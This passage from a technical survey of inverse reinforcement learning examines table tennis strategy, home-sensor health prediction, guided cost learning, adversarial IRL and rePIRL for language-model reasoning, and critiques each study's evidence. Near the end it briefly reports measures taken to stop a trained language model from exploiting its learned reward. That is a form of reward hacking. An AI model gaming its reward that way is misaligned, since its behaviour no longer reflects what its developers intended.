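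Other researchers have tried to remove the need for non-expert samples. In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, then derive a reward from its scores by regression. They report that their method, using only the expert's transitions and some heuristics, performs well against existing methods on a hill-climbing car and a highway simulator.

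Two recent studies leave the 2011 relative entropy method out of their comparisons, so they do not show how it would perform against current methods on the same data. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns from a fixed dataset supplied by a reference policy, so the relative entropy method would have been a natural baseline, but it is not among the eight baselines, which include CLARE. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also omits it, and gives two of its baselines the exact transition probabilities.

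### What distinguishes a table tennis expert

In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) took background samples from players of different skill. Seven players each played three games with the same skilled opponent: a cooperative game, one in which only the player competed, and one in which both competed. Only one player won the fully competitive game, taking 41 of 75 rallies, and that game supplied the demonstrations. The background samples came from all the games of the six losing players and from the winner's cooperative game.

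Each rally is a trajectory, and each stroke is one step. The features describe where the ball lands, its speed and angle, its position relative to the opponent, and whether the player won the rally. The researchers used rackets that produced no spin, because spin is hard to measure.

The experiments compared the relative entropy method with two maximum-margin methods. One looks for weights that separate the expert's average feature counts over a whole game from the other players' averages. The other compares the expert's next few strokes from each state with those other players made from similar states.

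For each test, the researchers left one player out of the training data. They then calculated how much more reward per stroke the expert earned than that player, ignoring the feature for winning. They also kept 20 of the expert's rallies out of training for this comparison.

| Player left out | Points, player to opponent | Margin over games | Margin over states | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
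| Naive 1 | 13:33 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Naive 2 | 17:33 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Naive 3 | 10:33 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Naive 4 | 5:33 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Naive 5 | 17:33 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Skilled 1 | 20:33 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The expert, playing cooperatively | none | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

All three methods give the expert a higher reward than every other player, and the gap is generally larger for players who won fewer points. Relative entropy and the margin over games rank the six losing players identically. Their ranking correlates at about 0.84 with the players' points, compared with 0.72 for the margin over states. With six players this difference means little, and the margin over states ranks Naive 3 last, which agrees with the opponent's judgment. The gaps cannot be compared in size between columns because each method sets its own scale.

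Naive 2 is close to the expert under all three rewards but lost 17:33. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this player chose similar shots but executed them badly, or that the features omit something important.

The relative entropy method and the margin over states also agree on most of the important features. Both favour shots that go diagonally to the opponent's backhand and land far to the side of the racket. They disagree on some weaker features. For example, relative entropy penalises shots near the far edge of the table, while the margin over states slightly favours them.

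The relative entropy calculation leaves out the players' unknown action probabilities, so the less skilled players are in effect the baseline. That suits a study of what makes the expert different, but a small weight, such as the one on ball speed, may only mean that the less skilled players hit the ball about as fast as the expert.

The study tests whether a reward can rank unseen players. No one trained a robot or a simulated player with that reward, so the results don't show whether it would produce good table tennis. The study also had only one expert, so the test cannot separate good strategy from that person's habits.

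### Predicting cognitive health from movement at home

In *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin and Cook (2020) applied the method to eight older people living in homes with motion and door sensors, four of them cognitively healthy and four with cognitive decline. Each day is one trajectory through a grid of the home. The 14 features measure time spent in places such as the bedroom or at the stove, and how active the resident was in some of them. Lin and Cook interpret the learned reward weights as the resident's preferences.

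They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict each resident's diagnosis from the weights. It had an accuracy of 0.84, a precision of 0.88, and a recall of 0.90.

The data consist of 148 months from healthy residents and 60 from residents with decline, so always answering "healthy" would be right 71% of the time. Lin and Cook say that precision and recall refer to detecting decline, but with these numbers of months, that would imply an accuracy of about 0.94. The figures are consistent if precision and recall refer to detecting healthy months, in which case the classifier recognised about 70% of the months with decline.

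An accuracy of 0.84 is also impossible with eight predictions, so the classifier must have labelled months or other parts of the record. If Lin and Cook left out one month at a time, other months from the same home remained in the training data. The classifier could then have learned to recognise the home from its layout and the resident's routine, without learning anything general about cognitive decline.

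It is also unclear how much the weights reflect the resident's preferences. The background samples are a subset of the resident's own days, so they come from the same behaviour as the demonstrations. Without a correction for the resident's action probabilities, the two feature averages would differ mostly by chance. Lin and Cook mention an estimated policy, but their printed formula for the sampled gradient doesn't include it.

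Their algorithm starts from random weights and stops when the gradient is within the slack. With 30 days of data and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a slack of 22% of a feature's possible range. For time spent in one place, that is more than five hours a day. Some weights could therefore stay close to their random starting values.

Lin and Cook also test statistically whether the two groups have different weights. The first 13 of the 14 p-values match the list for differences among the healthy residents alone, with one number left out. One of the two tables is probably a copying error, so the reported differences between the groups are not reliable.

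Lin and Cook don't report how well the same classifier would do with the plain feature averages, such as hours spent in the bedroom. Without that comparison, the accuracy of 0.84 gives no reason to think that inverse reinforcement learning helped with the prediction.

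## Updating the sampling policy while the reward is learned

A fixed set of background samples becomes less useful as learning proceeds, because the target distribution moves away from the policy that produced them. In guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, the learner follows each reward update by improving the sampling policy under the new reward and collecting more trajectories.

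### One round of guided cost learning

The method works with a cost, which is a negative reward, and trains a controller alongside it. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current controller a few times. The first controller either explores at random or roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
3. Update the cost on this pool with the importance-weighted gradient, using the mixture of all the controllers so far as the sampling distribution.
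4. Improve the controller a little against the new cost, then return to step 1.

This method updates the reward during a single policy search, whereas older methods ran a full policy search for every reward update. The policy doesn't have to be optimal for the current reward, because the importance weights correct for the difference. Gleave and Toyer note that a few steps of reinforcement learning per round can be enough.

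For step 4, Finn and colleagues use the latest runs to fit a linear model for each time step that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then use these models to compute a better controller, which minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. Because the models are accurate only near the recorded runs, a limit on relative entropy keeps the new controller close to the previous one. When they removed the entropy term in their point-mass test, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but no variance, so the sampler no longer produced any alternatives for the learner.

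In the ten-move problem, one extra round can improve both the reward weight and the effective sample size. The first set of eight uniform runs, whose best had nine right moves, gave a reward weight of 0.76 instead of 1.39. The ideal sampler for a weight of 0.76 moves right with probability 0.68. Suppose eight runs of this sampler have 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9 right moves. Fitting all sixteen runs together gives a weight of 1.35 and raises the effective sample size from 2.1 to 6.0. Eight more uniform runs, with 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 right moves, would have given a weight of 0.99 and an effective sample size of only 2.3.

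The fitted weights depend on which trajectories are drawn, but the advantage of the new sampler does not. At the true reward weight, importance weighting reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 3.3 in the long run when trajectories come from the mixture of the two samplers, compared with a factor of 22 when they come from the uniform policy alone.

### The price of new samples

The 2011 method can learn from logged data alone, but guided cost learning has to run every new controller in the environment or a simulator.

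Updating the controller while the cost is learned also means running behaviour that the current cost wrongly favours. Because the controller is trained to minimise the current cost, it tends to reach states whose cost is mistakenly low. Those runs are informative, because the demonstrations don't contain such behaviour and the next update can raise its cost. In the example of the track beside a cliff, however, the car would have to drive over the edge before the update could correct the cost. Optimising a bad cost on a real robot can do damage. When Finn and colleagues wrote a cost by hand for placing a plate in a dish rack, the resulting movement was so aggressive that it cracked a plate.

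The fixed-sample method has the advantage that, with a linear reward, its approximate dual is concave and stays the same throughout learning. In guided cost learning, the pool of samples changes every round. A referee for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked in a published report whether alternating between the two optimisations could lead to a local optimum.

The fixed-sample method usually needs further runs to train a policy on the reward it learns, whereas guided cost learning returns a trained controller along with the cost. Counting those runs narrows the difference in total interaction between the two methods.

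### The comparison on simulated and real robots

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy and path integral methods on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. They extended the older methods to neural-network costs and gave each two kinds of fixed samples, from random exploration and from a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

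Guided cost learning, with five new runs per round, could generally learn harder tasks than the older methods, which larger fixed sets of runs generally did not help. But updating the sampler was not enough by itself. Without the penalty on abrupt changes in the cost's slope, guided cost learning also failed to insert the peg.

Two further tasks used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. It had to place a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack, and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using camera images to locate the second cup. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the arm by hand. The only comparison was with the relative entropy method, which had done better than the path integral method in simulation. The two methods being compared used the same type of network and the same penalties, and started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

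| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy, fixed samples | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new policy from the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost without a network | 0% | 0% | not tested |

For pouring, the percentages in the table are the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions, not the share of pours that succeeded. Guided cost learning's 84.7% therefore means that about 13 almonds landed in the cup per pour, compared with 1.5 for the relative entropy method.

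The 10% and 84.7% figures also come from policies trained at different stages. The researchers trained the relative entropy policy after that method had learned a cost, whereas guided cost learning trained its controller while the cost was still changing. When they trained a new policy on guided cost learning's finished cost, the result fell to 34%, or about 5 almonds. The 34% and 10% figures are the closer comparison for judging the learned rewards, although the 34% seems to come from new cup positions, which would make it a harder test.

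Finn and colleagues explain that the cost functions learned for complex movements tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. For a new cup position, they found that rerunning the whole method was more reliable than reusing the learned cost function. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost function when necessary, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve.

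The comparison has other weaknesses. Guided cost learning's developers ran it, and they had adapted the relative entropy method to a kind of reward it was not designed for. The relative entropy method had 100 background samples for the dish and 150 for each cup position, compared with the 1,000 that led to a catch every time in ball-in-a-cup. Guided cost learning used even fewer, with 90 for the dish and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. But the robot tests tried only one fixed sampler, which stayed close to the demonstrations and so probably produced few informative failures. A wider sampler or a mixture might have done better.

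Even so, the result is good evidence that the choice of samples matters. The last reward update in guided cost learning is also a weighted fit to a fixed pool. Since the networks and penalties were the same, the difference most likely came from better samples in the pool. This partly answers another ICML referee, who asked whether policy learning was necessary or whether the older methods only needed a nonlinear cost. The referee who asked about local optima also asked why the submitted table listed the relative entropy results as "n/a", and the published table includes them.

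An adaptive sampler does not always give better results than a fixed set of samples. In Wu and colleagues' driving test, a fixed set of planner samples gave much better predictions than guided cost learning, which adapts its sampler.

### The reward as a classifier

A generative adversarial network consists of two models trained against each other. The generator imitates real examples, such as photographs, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given example is real. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* proves that guided cost learning is such a network, with the sampling policy as the generator and demonstrations as the real examples.

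The proof uses a discriminator of a special form:

D(τ) = P(τ | θ) / (P(τ | θ) + π(τ))

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. Here the learner already knows π(τ), the probability of the trajectory under the sampler, and only has to find the reward and the partition function. With a uniform baseline and equal numbers of demonstrations and background samples, three results follow:

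- Training the constant Z brings the average of D(τ) over the combined set to one half, the actual share of demonstrations. Solving this condition for Z gives the importance sampling estimate of the partition function.
- The gradient for the reward weights is f̂ minus the average of 2D(τ)f(τ) over the combined set, so 2D(τ) is the importance weight. A trajectory with an 80% probability of being a demonstration has a weight of 1.6, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of 0.02.
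- The generator maximises the average of ln D(τ) − ln(1 − D(τ)). This equals the expected return plus the sampler's entropy, minus ln Z, so it is the same objective as in step 4.

The equivalence requires using the current model's probabilities for the demonstrations. With fixed samples that hardly overlapped with the demonstrations, using these probabilities made the reward weight much too large. Updating the sampler to follow the learned reward increases the overlap.

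Recovering a reward requires knowing the density π(τ). Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses an ordinary discriminator that does not include this density. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, that discriminator outputs one half for every input, so it contains no information about the reward.

### From trajectories to single steps

The equivalence was a theoretical result with no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to test the trajectory version, and found that it learned very poorly. They attribute this to the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories, a problem that also affects fixed samples over long horizons.

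Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, classifies single state-action pairs:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function, not one of the features. The classifier compares it with the probability of a single action instead of the product of probabilities over the whole trajectory, so mismatches no longer compound. The method therefore does not use importance sampling, and Gleave and Toyer say it needs fewer special tricks than guided cost learning. It still has to run the policy after each update.

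At the optimum, f(s, a) is the log of the expert's action probability. In the ten-move problem, f is ln 0.8 for a right move and ln 0.2 for a left move, and the difference, 1.39, is the correct reward weight. But in the door example, f is 3 higher for opening the door, although the reward comes only afterwards. Used as a reward, f therefore has the same fault as a reward learned from short segments.

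To separate the reward from its consequences, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

This has the same form as the log ratio in Uchibe's method, which learns from fixed sets of transitions. In the door example, h accounts for the value of getting the door open, and g assigns the reward of 3 to the state where the door is open. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, each action has one outcome, and the dynamics meet a condition on how states are connected.

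In tests, the method imitated experts about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning when the environment stayed the same, and did much better when the dynamics changed. It outperformed the trajectory version in both settings.

### A recursive method that drops the weights

Recursive deep inverse reinforcement learning, from Ghanem and colleagues, updates the reward after each new observation of the expert. Its derivation starts from the sampled partition function of guided cost learning, but the final algorithm has no importance weights.

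Ghanem and colleagues replace the log of the average weight with an upper bound:

ln (average of wⱼ) ≤ average of ln wⱼ + C

The constant C depends only on the smallest and largest possible weights. ln wⱼ is the return minus the log of the sampling probability, and the sampling probability does not depend on the current reward parameters. Minimising the bound therefore means raising the average return of the demonstrations relative to the unweighted average return of the background samples.

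Equal importance weights are correct if the sampler already matches the target distribution, but they fail with a fixed sampler. In the ten-move problem, the eight uniform runs average 5.5 right moves, so the gradient would be 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 for any reward weight. Only changing the sampler can bring this gradient to zero, and without that change the reward weight would grow without limit.

The bound can also be very loose. If the sampling density varies by a factor of e³²⁰, as in the earlier forty-step example with a Gaussian planner, C is more than 318. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's tightness depends on the sampler and the form of the cost, and rely on their experiments to show that it is useful.

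The experiments used five standard control tasks and a simulated radar that chases a moving target. In the radar task, the target has to infer the radar's reward, which measures how precisely the radar can locate the target. Every method used model predictive path integral control as its sampler. The table omits one control task, the two-legged walking robot Walker2d, because Ghanem and colleagues give only learning curves for it. Scores for the other four control tasks are relative to the expert's return.

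| Task | Guided cost learning | Adversarial method | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar: drive a weak car up a hill | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah: run with a two-legged robot | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hopper: hop with a one-legged robot | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Radar (total reward) | 423 | 197 | 925 |

The recursive method has the highest score on every task in the table, but the scores are averages over all training episodes, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final result is. Some of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah, for example, the standard deviation is 0.59 for the recursive method and 1.27 for guided cost learning. Gleave and Toyer also warn generally about tests where episodes can end early. In Hopper, a constant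 positive reward until the robot falls can be enough to produce behaviour that looks competent.

Guided cost learning and the adversarial method score about the same on the four control tasks in the table, and guided cost learning does better on the radar task. These results don't suggest that single-step classification is always better. One possible reason is that a planner with access to a simulator can stay close to the target distribution, which makes trajectory weights more even.

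### Learning rewards for reasoning steps

Trajectory weights are well suited to language models. In *rePIRL*, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Adding a token has only one possible outcome, so the bias towards lucky outcomes doesn't arise. The learned reward scores each token of a solution, which gives the model feedback before it reaches a final answer.

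A solution's importance weight is the exponential of its total learned reward, divided by its probability under the current model. For long solutions, that probability is tiny and varies enormously. One of the two models tested starts with an entropy of about 0.80 per token, so an extra 100 tokens multiply the weight by about e⁸⁰ unless the learned reward offsets this. *rePIRL* calculates with logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't stop the weight from concentrating on a few solutions.

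The final algorithm also departs from the estimator in two ways, so its update is no longer the exact likelihood gradient. First, it applies importance weights only to solutions with a wrong final answer, and treats the model's correct solutions as additional expert data. Second, it uses the average reward per token in the loss, instead of the total, to discourage the model from exploiting the reward.

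Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the expert solutions, four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. The trained models were the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main baseline was the same reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded only for correct final answers.

| Model and subject | Final-answer reward only | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 31.7% | 33.5% |
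| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 35.5% | 39.8% |

About three quarters of the smaller model's gain in mathematics comes from one 30-problem competition, where it went from one correct answer to three (3.3% to 10%). When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of taking only the most likely one, the gains in mathematics fell to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one.

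It is hard to tell how much the importance weights contributed. In one test, *rePIRL* outperformed a version that replaced the weights with extra policy updates on all the mathematics tasks. But when the smaller model's correct solutions no longer counted as expert data, its average in mathematics fell to 31.7%, the same as with the final-answer reward alone. The gain therefore also depended on knowing which answers were correct, information that isn't available in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

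The learned reward worked better than the pouring cost when the researchers reused it. They froze the reward and used it to train a new copy of the larger model on a different set of mathematics problems, without using the correct final answers. The result was comparable to training with correct answers, although they added a small penalty for badly formatted output to limit exploitation of the reward.

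Other recent work avoids estimating the partition function. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) presents PARED, a method that learns a reward by distinguishing expert responses from others, using selected features of the whole response. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) builds on the single-step adversarial method and notes that adversarial training tends to be unstable. *rePIRL* had the same problem in preliminary experiments, and counting the model's correct solutions as expert data made training more stable.
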